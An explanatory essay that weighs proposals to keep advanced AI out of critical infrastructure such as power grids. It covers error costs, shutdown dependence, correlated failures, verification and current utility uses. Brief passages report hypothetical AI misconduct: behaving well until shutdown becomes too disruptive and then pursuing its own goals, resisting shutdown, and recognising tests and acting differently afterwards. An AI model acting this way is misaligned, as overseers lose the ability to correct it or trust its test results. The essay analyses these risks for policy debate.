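# Should Advanced AI Be Confined to Low-Stakes Uses and Kept Out of Critical Infrastructure?

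## What would it mean to confine AI to low-stakes uses?

Confining artificial intelligence (AI) to low-stakes uses means permitting it in some fields and forbidding it in others. Such a rule is called a domain limit. Companies could use advanced AI (general-purpose models at or near the leading edge, and the agents built on them) in fields like entertainment and sales, where mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. They could not use it to run electricity, water, transport and the other systems on which a society depends. Some people prefer to regulate AI by field rather than regulate how developers build and test their models. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2024), compared general-purpose models to web browsers and calculators, whose makers cannot prevent every harmful use. Howard wanted governments to regulate applications in areas such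 as health care and critical infrastructure instead, which is less restrictive than a ban.

The same learning technique could be used in a model that recommends films for a streaming service and in one that helps a grid operator with dispatch, which means deciding which power stations run and how much each produces so that supply keeps matching demand. If the film model makes a mistake, a viewer watches ten dull minutes and picks something else. A mistake in dispatch can overload a line or leave a region short of power, and the operator may have only minutes to notice.

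The idea of keeping AI out of critical infrastructure predates chatbots. In *AI Risk*, Tozzi (2018) judged that AI's risks outweighed its rewards in managing such infrastructure, though the word "yet" in the headline suggested that this could change. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) instead calls for integrating American technology, including "trustworthy" AI, to make the country more resilient. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as fast becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, with adoption running ahead of safeguards. A strict domain limit would therefore require some operators to remove AI that they already use.

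### What counts as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means, roughly, the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the standard US definition to a law that Congress enacted shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It covers systems and assets "so vital" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Governments then turn the idea into lists. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive that the European Union (2022) adopted, has eleven "sectors of high criticality" and seven "other critical sectors". The US list, in CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, has sixteen. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which coordinates the protection of these systems in the United States.)

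| Field | EU sectors under NIS2 | US sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Energy | Energy; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; dams |
| Water | Drinking water; waste water | Water and wastewater |
| Transport and post | Transport; postal and courier services | Transportation systems |
| Finance | Banking; financial market infrastructures | Financial services |
| Health | Health | Healthcare and public health |
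| Digital services | Digital infrastructure; business IT services; digital providers | Communications; information technology |
| Government and defence | Public administration | Government services and facilities; emergency services; defense industrial base |
| Industry and food | Manufacturing; chemicals; food; waste management | Critical manufacturing; chemical; food and agriculture |
| Space and research | Space; research | No sector of their own |
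| Places that draw crowds | No sector of their own | Commercial facilities |

Many of the differences are only in how the lists classify the same things. A nuclear power station has its own sector in the US and would fall under electricity producers in the EU. The entries that complicate a domain limit are in the digital and commercial rows. The EU's digital providers are online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. The American commercial sector, according to CISA's *Commercial Facilities Sector*, includes film studios, broadcasters, casinos, hotels, stadiums and shopping malls. Much of entertainment and sales is therefore already on one official list or the other. CISA includes these places mainly because large crowds can move about freely in them, which makes them hard to protect, rather than because people depend on films. But a legislature that barred AI from every listed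 sector could ban the film recommender along with the dispatch model.

Listing individual assets has also been difficult. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 by 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants. From 2009 the department screened nominations against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and effects on national security. By May 2021 the resulting list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier.

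CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* that the agency was narrowing its attention further, from whole sectors to the systems whose disruption would do the most damage. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported that CISA had picked about 100 companies by matching those that provide the most important functions against what foreign hackers seemed to value. The work extends beyond those companies. If a port is vital, Andersen explained, CISA must also talk to its energy and telecommunications suppliers.

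This suggests that sectors are a poor basis for the rule. A water company handles payroll as well as chlorine dosing, and only a dosing error could poison people.

### Operational technology and the levels of a plant

The pump is part of the company's operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, while payroll is part of its information technology (IT). Within OT, engineers treat functional safety as a separate category. It is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, such as shutting down ("tripping") a turbine that spins too fast.

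Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe the network that joins all this as a stack of levels. In a power station, Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, such as a thermometer on a bearing or a valve that admits steam. At Level 1, local controllers read the sensors and move the valves. At Level 2, operators monitor and control a single process from their screens. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business office and the wider company, with their planning, billing and email.

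Different kinds of AI are used at different levels. A narrow system does one task, such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text, answers in language and can operate other software. An AI agent uses a model to choose and carry out actions with little or no human approval of each step. Guidance on AI in OT from CISA, ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and partner agencies from five other countries places predictive machine learning mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and LLMs mostly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some modern controllers at Level 1 already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. The agencies also point out that engineers usually build randomness into an LLM's output, so the same question can get different answers. Such variation is undesirable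 in a valve controller, though harmless in a draft email.

A program's level is only a rough guide to its influence, though. An LLM in the business office may have no connection to a valve but still draft the maintenance schedule that sets when a crew next inspects the valve.

### What "stakes" consist of

A low-stakes use is one in which any single error does little harm and can be undone. This definition involves several quantities. In a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rank scenarios of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, by severity and persistence. Severity combines how many people an event affects with how badly it affects them. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. The lowest category is "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.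 Next is "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and which people can contain only with difficulty. Human extinction is at the top.

To judge the stakes of an ordinary error, it helps to ask how badly it hurts a person, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how long people have to catch the error before the damage happens. More often than one might expect, an error can be reversible and still leave no time to catch it. A grid operator can usually restore power after a blackout, but a patient whose ventilator stopped may suffer permanent harm before anyone has time to step in.

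The film recommender scores high on reach, since a popular service has millions of viewers, but low on the other three. Dispatch scores high on severity and reach, and leaves little time. The definition of a low-stakes use covers only single errors, so it leaves out harm that builds up from many small ones.

The agencies' model assessment for operators describes a hypothetical case between these two: an AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The agencies list the risk that a wrong prediction leads the company to replace equipment too early. Missing a failure would be worse, but a technician with a vibration sensor has weeks to find it. The system works inside critical infrastructure, on OT data, but its stakes are closer to a warehouse's than a control room's, provided the technician keeps checking. Stix and colleagues allow for such cases by judging the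 "deployment context", which combines the intended use and the environment. Their examples of high-stakes contexts include critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research itself.

### Five versions of the proposal

Proposals to keep AI out of critical infrastructure, or to allow it only under certain conditions, fall into five groups, ordered roughly from strictest to mildest.

The first version is to keep AI out of critical infrastructure entirely. In CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025), Jennifer Sensiba suggests banning it from systems such as power generation, gas lines and water treatment. She borrows from emergency management the idea that a disaster happens only when a hazard meets something vulnerable. If no one can guarantee that a rogue AI will never appear, she would keep AI away from what it could wreck. Sensiba would also cap the other resources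 that an AI program may control, and she expects the ban to be enforceable because inspectors already visit most of these plants. The article sometimes describes a ban on any use of AI and sometimes a much narrower ban on control by AI.

Version 1 also needs a careful definition of AI. The agencies' guidance defines AI as any system that turns inputs into predictions, recommendations or decisions. It includes ladder logic (the rule-based programming of ordinary industrial controllers) and some of the safety systems that shut plants down. A ban using this definition would remove protections that contain no machine learning, so version 1 only makes sense as a ban on AI that learns from data.

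Version 2 excludes general-purpose AI, meaning LLMs and the agents built on them, but allows narrow systems. Given what "advanced AI" means, this is the most literal reading of a proposal to confine it. The closest argument comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a *New York Times* passage reproduced in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (Goforth, 2025). Marcus argues that developers cannot guarantee that generative systems will follow safety instructions, whereas specialised systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold or Waymo's driving software, are too narrow to misbehave in that way. The passage is not about infrastructure, but one of its two examples of acceptable AI drives cars through traffic, so Marcus is clearly worried about the breadth of the system rather than the stakes of the field.

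Version 3 forbids autonomous control, so AI may advise but a person decides. In February 2026, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill along these lines, SB 1011, after an earlier attempt stalled in the state Assembly. According to E&E News' *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, it would require human oversight wherever a utility deploys AI in its electricity or gas infrastructure, and human involvement in high-risk decisions. *Do Less, Government*, a blog post by the technologist officialmscott, applies the same rule to government AI, which may give a human reviewer non-binding summaries about energy and water controls but "must not decide or act". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, would forbid giving AI nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions over nuclear weapons.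 Under such a rule, software could still help officers read a radar screen.

Version 4 would keep AI out of safety functions. A learned model could run a turbine from minute to minute, but a conventional system would control its emergency shutdown. The agencies come close to this position for LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They do not extend this objection to all machine learning, since their examples of AI in local controllers include small models that help maintain a known safe state. Version 4 would exclude those models too wherever they perform a safety function.

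Version 5 allows AI only after assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its supporters disagree about how much evidence that takes. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that whoever deploys an autonomous system should be able to state the probability of a given failure and justify the figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who write on catastrophic risks from AI, likewise put the burden of proof on whoever wants AI to oversee critical infrastructure. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note from the US standards institute NIST, Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect that infrastructure will rely on AI more and more, and they treat trustworthiness as the condition for adopting it. Lee (2026), who runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security, argues in *Critical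 infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that operators should be able to see what is happening on their OT networks before they add AI to them. A demanding form of version 5 could keep AI out for years, while a form lax enough for the White House to accept today would change almost nothing.

Four uses in the electricity industry show how the versions differ in practice.

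| Version | Narrow model forecasts demand for an operator | LLM drafts maintenance plans in the office | Narrow model dispatches power stations without approval | Narrow model decides when to trip a turbine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI at all | No | No | No | No |
| 2. No general-purpose AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. No autonomous control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4. No AI in safety functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
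| 5. AI only after assurance | With evidence | With evidence | With evidence | With evidence |

The order from strict to mild does not hold for versions 2 and 3. Under version 2, an operator could let a narrow model run dispatch unsupervised, but a clerk could not use an LLM to tidy a maintenance plan. Version 3 would forbid the first and allow the second. A legislature can also combine versions. McNerney's bill, for example, requires both testing before use and a human in the loop.

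## Why keep advanced AI out of critical infrastructure?

Supporters of a domain limit give five main reasons. Even a rare error in a vital service can do enormous harm. Once a service depends on an AI system, people may be unable to switch the system off without seriously disrupting the service. If many sites use the same model, it can fail at all of them at once. Operators who leave the work to AI may lose the skill to do it themselves. Nobody can yet verify what a general-purpose model will do in every situation. A person can accept some of these reasons and reject others, and they do not all apply to the same kinds of AI.

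### Rare errors and large losses

Any AI system will sometimes make a mistake. If one mistake in a vital service can do enough damage, even a very low error rate leaves a serious risk.

Past power failures show how large the damage can be. In August 2003 a blackout across eight US states and Ontario left 50 million people without electricity, and estimates of the US cost run from $4 billion to $10 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, a control-room alarm at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had stopped working, so operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost of the Texas freeze and power cuts of February 2021 at $80 billion to $130 billion, with at least 111 deaths. In April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*,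 by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, describes how gaps in voltage control and other local problems led generators to disconnect one after another.

FirstEnergy's alarm was not an AI system. Anything operators rely on can fail in this way, so the argument has to be about how often AI fails and how much damage follows. Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to recommend products, and a grid operator uses an AI agent for dispatch. For each, the expected yearly loss is the number of decisions, times the share that go badly wrong, times the loss from each bad decision.

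| Invented figures | Shopping assistant | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Share that go wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Loss each time | $20 | $5 billion |
| Expected errors a year | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss a year | $200,000 | $500 million |

The grid agent makes a tenth as many decisions as the shop's agent, and each is 10,000 times less likely to go wrong. But an error costs 250 million times as much, so the expected loss is still 2,500 times higher. To match the shop's expected loss, developers would have to cut the grid agent's error rate to one in 25 billion. Alternatively, engineers could install conventional protection that limits the damage from each failure to $2 million, which might be much easier and would not require a better model.

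The loss of $500 million a year is also an average. The agent would fail about once a decade and lose nothing in other years. It would have about a 60% chance of going five years without a failure, so a good record over that period would give the operator only weak evidence that it was safe.

The operator can count the agent's decisions, but the other two inputs are much less certain. Showing that a system fails only once in 10 million decisions takes extensive testing. If the true rate were one in a million, the expected loss would be $5 billion a year. At one in 100 million, it would be $50 million, still 250 times the shop's loss.

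The cost of a failure is also hard to estimate. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outage records from five American utilities, each covering 6 to 17 years. They found no typical large blackout. Above a certain size, the chance that a blackout costs more than *c* falls in proportion to *c*^−α, where α ranged from 0.73 to 1.47 across the utilities. When α is 0.75, blackouts that cost ten times as much are only 5.6 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in cost adds more to the total loss than the step below it. In four of the five utilities α was 1 or less, so the average cost would be infinite if the curve continued forever. Real blackouts have some maximum cost, but even allowing for that, Ahmad and Dobson judged that estimating the average would take an impractical amount of data.

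*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, an earlier study of the whole North American transmission grid, reported an exponent of 1 and concluded that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because with an exponent of exactly 1, blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare, and each tenfold band of sizes adds the same amount to the total risk. Still, under either set of figures, a planner who ignored the rare, huge blackouts would miss much of the risk. The $5 billion in the example could easily be far too low.

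The example leaves out whoever would make those million decisions if the AI did not. Suppose that human dispatchers would fail badly once in 5 million decisions. Their expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and the AI would save $500 million. High stakes increase the value of a more reliable system as well as the danger of a less reliable one. Rare errors are therefore a reason to exclude AI only if it is less reliable than whatever it would replace, or if nobody can tell which is more reliable.

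### Restricting the place instead of the model

In the example, the more reliable system was also the more dangerous one because of where it worked. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that a loss-of-control malfunction is likely to have worse consequences in a high-stakes context, though it is not necessarily more likely to happen there. A context is high-stakes in this sense only if a malfunction would do severe harm, and if complexity and lack of time make it likely to set off further failures before anyone can step in.

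Stix and colleagues' practical reason for starting with context is that researchers know too little about the models themselves. A regulator who wanted to restrict only models capable of causing a loss of control would need to know which abilities are dangerous, what those abilities consist of and how much of each is too much. Researchers disagree on all three. For example, they dispute whether a model would have to be able to copy itself to cause a loss of control. Without waiting for them to agree, a water company can decide not to let a model control its pumps. Stix and colleagues would also limit what a system can reach and what it may do there, which leaves room for some uses inside infrastructure.

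Jennifer Sensiba's article for CleanTechnica adds a longer-term reason. Governments can watch AI companies today partly because serious development takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Sensiba expects computers to keep shrinking until people can build dangerous AI at home. Regulators could then no longer watch every developer, but they could still inspect critical infrastructure such as waterworks.

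The evidence for restricting AI in critical infrastructure in particular is weaker than the argument for it. Stix and colleagues drew their list of high-stakes contexts partly from published scenarios of loss of control. Of the 12 scenarios they found concrete enough to plot on a graph, two took place in critical infrastructure. Because the scenarios are imagined, they show what researchers worry about but can't establish how often such events would happen.

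Stix and colleagues also doubt that limits on where AI is used would last, because as AI becomes more capable, companies and governments will gain more by using it in sensitive places, and competitors will push them to do so. Society would then enter what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI system has enough resources, access and authority to cause a loss of control, or could get them without further help, and only a trigger is missing. This could happen because people hand over control step by step, or because an AI system gains access that nobody meant it to have.

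A malfunction would trigger the loss of control. It could be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what its developers or users intended, or a "pure malfunction", where the system stops working as it should. Stix and colleagues give the example of some early GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain rare string of letters. Solving misalignment would not prevent faults like this. Since nobody can rule out every fault, the researchers conclude that in a state of vulnerability "every deployment is a roll of the dice" and that a loss of control would probably come eventually.

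How long "eventually" takes depends on the yearly probability, though. At 1% a year, the risk reaches even odds after about 69 years, while at one in a million a year it takes roughly 690,000. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so a government cannot use their argument to decide how much benefit to give up to avoid the risk. Most pure malfunctions would also probably end with an operator turning the system off.

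### The cost of switching off

Advanced AI may be hard to turn off once a city depends on it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that companies should not deploy AI where shutting it down would be "extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure". This is part of a wider rule the paper proposes, that AI should stay out of high-risk settings until it has been conclusively shown to be safe.

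Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people hand an AI system a task such as running an energy grid because it does the task well. Over time the system accumulates unwritten practical knowledge, and the people who once did the work lose their skills or retire. By then, switching it off means losing the service. Customers and companies that benefit from the system resist a shutdown, and others hesitate because it would make the supply less reliable. Meanwhile, an AI catastrophe could unfold too quickly for a long debate. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a scenario in which an AI system behaves well until so many people use it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, and only then pursues its own goals. But dependence would be a problem even if no AI system ever did this.

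Another invented calculation shows how dependence on AI can delay a shutdown. Suppose an operator suspects that its AI is about to cause $20 billion of damage, but switching it off would cause a blackout costing $2 billion. If the operator compares only expected costs, it should switch the AI off only when the chance of the damage is above 10%, which is the cost of the shutdown divided by the damage avoided. If a backup can take over, so that a shutdown costs only $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the operator can act on a weak warning. False alarms would also cost less, which matters because most weak warnings would probably be false.

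One proposal would make such a shutdown less disruptive by requiring a fallback. Companies that supply widely used AI would have to build and test, in advance, a way to keep each important service going without it, much as hospitals must have backup power. For instance, a company might use a new model to defend its network. If the developer learned that copies of the model were colluding in an attack, it would warn its customers and switch the work to an older, weaker model that it trusted more, while human staff watched the network closely. Regulators would have to require this because developers profit from normal operation, while the rest of society would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

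If a model is attacked, it is not obvious what to fall back to. An older model might be open to the same attack, and after several years it might also be generations behind, so that switching to it would badly damage the service. Some backups would have to run all the time. A student can wait an hour for an AI tutor to come back, but a few seconds without control could wreck delicate machinery. A developer can also switch only the models that run on servers it controls.

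A stricter version of the proposal would keep generally intelligent AI out of critical infrastructure and admit only narrow systems proven not to be misaligned. This adds a demanding test to version 2 of the domain limit. Such a rule might become possible if research succeeds, since researchers would first have to develop the proofs. An ordinary fallback requirement is much closer to what utilities already do, and where it works, it removes a large part of the shutdown argument for a ban.

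### Losing the skill to run things by hand

The simplest fallback when an AI system fails is a person who can do the job. But people keep a skill by using it, and an AI system that handles routine work takes away most of their practice. They then have to take over in an emergency, when the work is hardest. Hendrycks and colleagues call the general loss of skill "enfeeblement" and fear that people would have little reason to learn how the systems around them work.

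Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with the film *WALL-E* but offer no measurements of operators losing their skills. The 2003 blackout shows a related problem, in which operators lacked information rather than skill. FirstEnergy's staff relied on an alarm to alert them to problems, and when it failed they took no action that might have contained the outage. An AI system that monitored the grid and decided what to do could leave operators both uninformed and out of practice.

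A utility could prevent some of this by running drills, or by having staff operate the grid themselves for a few shifts each month. That uses up part of the saving that made the AI attractive, so a company under pressure may cut it. A regulator could make the drills compulsory. This would be a far smaller intervention than banning AI, and it would also help with conventional automation.

Drills do not help if too few people are on duty. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) describes how a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street at dark traffic signals when San Francisco lost power in December 2025. Waymo has remote staff for such cases, but so many cars stopped at once that the staff appear to have been overwhelmed.

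### One fault at many sites

The cars stopped together because they ran the same software and encountered the same problem. Engineers usually protect vital services with spare capacity, assuming that only a few parts will fail at a time. If every power station on a grid used the same model, an input that caused an error at one station could cause the same error at all of them.

Suppose a grid has ten power stations and can cope with losing two on the same day but not three. Each station's AI fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, three or more stations will fail on the same day about once in 23,000 years. If the same flaw causes all of them to fail together, the grid will go down about once every three years. Each station is equally reliable in both cases, so an inspector who tested only one would not see the difference.

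When a model runs on its developer's servers, a single fault can also affect all its users at once. When GPT-4 began to produce nonsense in early 2024, OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. Most users could tolerate the delay at the time, but a control room could not have waited that long.

An obvious response is to buy models from different companies. Safety engineers often do something similar by using several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that such designs assume separate components fail under different conditions. That assumption looks weak for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose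 the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this correlation comes from the questions, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, just as some wrong answers in an exam are tempting to anyone. Neither study tested models that control equipment, so the figures suggest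 that buying from several suppliers may not prevent shared errors, but they are not an estimate of how often power stations would fail together.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment closer to engineering. AI agents wrote many versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers took the 48 versions that passed an initial test and ran them on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A well-known 1986 experiment found the same problem among human programmers, so it is not unique to AI.

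Ron and colleagues then combined the programs in groups of three and used each group's majority output. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups did not fail at all. But if the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed less than once per million inputs, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's safety more than a hundredfold. The experiment also concerns AI that writes a program, which engineers can then test and leave unchanged, rather than a model that makes decisions while the equipment is running.

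### The problem of verification

Engineers want evidence of how a component will behave in the conditions it will face before they trust it with people's lives. Carchidi argues that such evidence is not yet available for complex machine-learning models. A guarantee would have to cover accuracy, meaning the output is right for the intended use, and consistency, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Developers can make an LLM more consistent by removing the randomness in how it chooses words, but it may then give the same wrong answer each time.

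With conventional software, engineers can read the code and check that it does what the specification requires. The safety researchers Eric Marsden and Véronique Steyer, quoted by Carchidi, say such methods do not carry over to large neural networks because people cannot follow how the network reaches its output, the output can vary, and the network may keep learning from new data after testing.

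General-purpose models are harder still to verify because they have so many possible uses. A model that forecasts electricity demand takes in weather data and past demand and returns a number. Testers can describe its normal inputs and reject a forecast that is obviously too high. But an agent built on an LLM may receive any text and respond with any action its tools allow, so nobody can list all the situations in advance.

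Hendrycks and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system could deceive its testers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote engine software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, so cars passed the tests but polluted more on the road. An advanced AI system might similarly learn to behave well when it recognises a test and differently afterwards. If so, more testing of the same kind would not solve the problem.

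Nobody can verify people either. A grid company cannot prove what a dispatcher will do under pressure, so it relies on training, procedures and supervision, and it might do the same with AI. However, companies have long experience of how dispatchers make mistakes, while a model's mistakes may be unlike any a supervisor has seen. Copies of a model are also identical, unlike two dispatchers trained at different companies.

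The lack of verification is also a reason to wait rather than to exclude AI forever. Carchidi wants the US government to invest $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, in the hope of building systems that can offer guarantees. Someone who accepts this argument should favour version 5, which allows AI into critical infrastructure once the evidence is good enough.

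### Which reasons apply to narrow systems?

Most of the case does not depend on AI being general or especially advanced.

| Reason | Does it apply to narrow systems? | What advanced AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Rare errors do great harm | Yes | More kinds of action, and so more kinds of error |
| Switching off is too costly | Yes, if the service depends on them | Dependence across many tasks, and possibly resistance to shutdown |
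| Operators lose skill | Yes, for the task they take over | Loss of planning and judgement as well as routine skills |
| Many sites fail together | Yes, if the sites use the same product | A shared model across different sectors |
| Nobody can verify the system | Partly, though testers can define the task | Tasks and inputs too varied to list |
| The system may deceive its testers | Hardly at all | An ability to recognise tests and plan around them |

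Version 2 of the proposal would still allow a narrow model to dispatch power stations without approval, even though such a model could cause a blackout, become impossible to switch off and leave its operators out of practice. Someone who worries mainly about those dangers should prefer version 3, which forbids autonomous control by any AI, or at least version 4, which keeps AI out of safety functions.

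The case for singling out general-purpose AI rests mostly on concerns about verification and deception. That case is strong for an agent that can operate a substation, but much weaker for an LLM that tidies a maintenance plan in the office, provided an engineer checks the plan and the company could write the next one without the LLM.

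## What does AI already do in critical infrastructure?

Electricity companies use AI to forecast demand, rank maintenance work, search documents and suggest ways to relieve overloaded lines. In most of these uses, a person decides whether to act on the AI's advice. In Switzerland, however, software has been activating reserve power without a person's approval since 2025. There are few good measurements of the value of these uses.

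### Forecasts, maintenance and paperwork

Grid operators schedule power stations before they know how much electricity people will use, so a better forecast lets them pay for less spare capacity. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to repair first. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, is moving towards AI-driven forecasting with Google, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. In both uses, the AI normally advises people, so a planner can overrule a forecast and a crew can inspect a transformer before replacing it.

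AI also helps with the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. PJM, which runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 US states, uses a tool called HyperQ to review developers' applications. According to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), HyperQ checks, for example, whether a developer has proved that it controls the land, and flags possible gaps for PJM's staff. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, writes that this frees staff for other work but does not say how much time it saves. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning.

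At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, a generative AI system searches the plant's files and gathers information for filings to federal regulators. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), an analysis of Senator McNerney's bill, calls this the first commercial use of generative AI at any US nuclear power facility. A wrong answer could lead to a mistake in a filing, but the system does not help run the reactor.

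The same analysis describes how utilities combine sensors with predictive models to estimate wildfire risk. Smoke maps help them project where a fire will spread, so they can plan further protection and evacuations. This too is advice, although people may have to act on it within hours.

Other utility equipment acts on its own without machine learning. An automatic recloser cuts the power when it senses a fault on a line and restores it if the fault was temporary. Some gas valves close by themselves when pipeline pressure changes or a sensor detects an earthquake. Utilities accept this because a person would react too slowly, and the devices follow simple rules that engineers can test. McNerney's bill, as first introduced, would have covered these devices along with AI.

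### Advice in the control room

Control-room assistants are closer to the physical grid. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, built one to deal with congestion, which occurs when more power is due to flow through a line than it can safely carry. Operators can pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive, or change the grid's topology (how substations connect the lines), which costs very little. But there are so many possible topologies that a person can consider only a few.

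*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of a tool for grid operators, which covers nine substations. Each evening, the tool uses the next day's forecast of supply and demand to calculate how heavily each switching plan would load the lines, including if a component failed. It shows operators the trade-off between lower loading and fewer switching operations, and they choose a plan. Fairly simple plans could often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20% compared with leaving the grid's topology unchanged.

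That baseline makes the tool look better than a comparison with normal practice would, since operators already change the topology themselves. Viebahn and colleagues report that GridOptions also improved significantly on the plans that operators often consider, but they give no figure for this and left a study of many congested days for later. Although the tool could have produced new plans every day, TenneT began with a fixed shortlist, partly because operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before they could safely use it.

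It is debatable whether GridOptions is AI. Viebahn and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the paper's keywords, but the first version calculates a very large number of cases and then finds the best path through them. They mention machine learning only as a way to speed up the tool later. A ban on AI that learns from data would not cover GridOptions, but one based on the security agencies' much broader definition would.

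*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes the first AI tools in transmission control rooms as limited to giving operators context and recommendations. Few grid operators have gone further. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that tools for optimising grid topology were still being tested or giving limited support in control rooms, and that only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning for this. Khan writes that PJM, a US grid operator, is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is nevertheless funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

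### An autopilot for reserve power

The clearest example of AI acting alone is at Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid. Supply and demand must constantly match to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When a weather forecast is wrong or a power station changes its output, Swissgrid makes up the difference with control energy, which is power that suppliers have offered to add or remove at short notice. Steiner explains in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot predicts how much control energy the grid is about to need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators regularly check the results but do not approve each decision.

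At first, the software only recommended what to do. Operators who had activated control energy themselves for decades doubted that a machine could do it better, and they hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid even brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company switched to automatic activation. If a law now required a person to approve each decision, Swissgrid would have to return to a way of working that its operators had largely avoided.

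The autopilot has saved money, but the saving is easy to overstate. Swissgrid (2026) reported that its procurement costs, excluding the power reserve and some shared costs, fell from 684.5 million Swiss francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025. The company credits mainly the autopilot and better procurement processes, but doesn't say how much of the 222 million fall came from each. Its annual report says the autopilot has saved "tens of millions of francs", and Swissinfo puts the saving at €20 million, which would be less than a tenth of the fall.

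Even the €20 million saving depends on the baseline. The fairest comparison is with what operators would have spent on the same days, since weather and power prices change from year to year. The figure also leaves out any change in the risk of failure. A ban would eliminate most or all of the saving, but it might also remove a way for the grid to fail. If the autopilot activated too much or too little power, it would probably just waste money at first, but a large enough error could push the frequency away from 50 hertz before an operator noticed.

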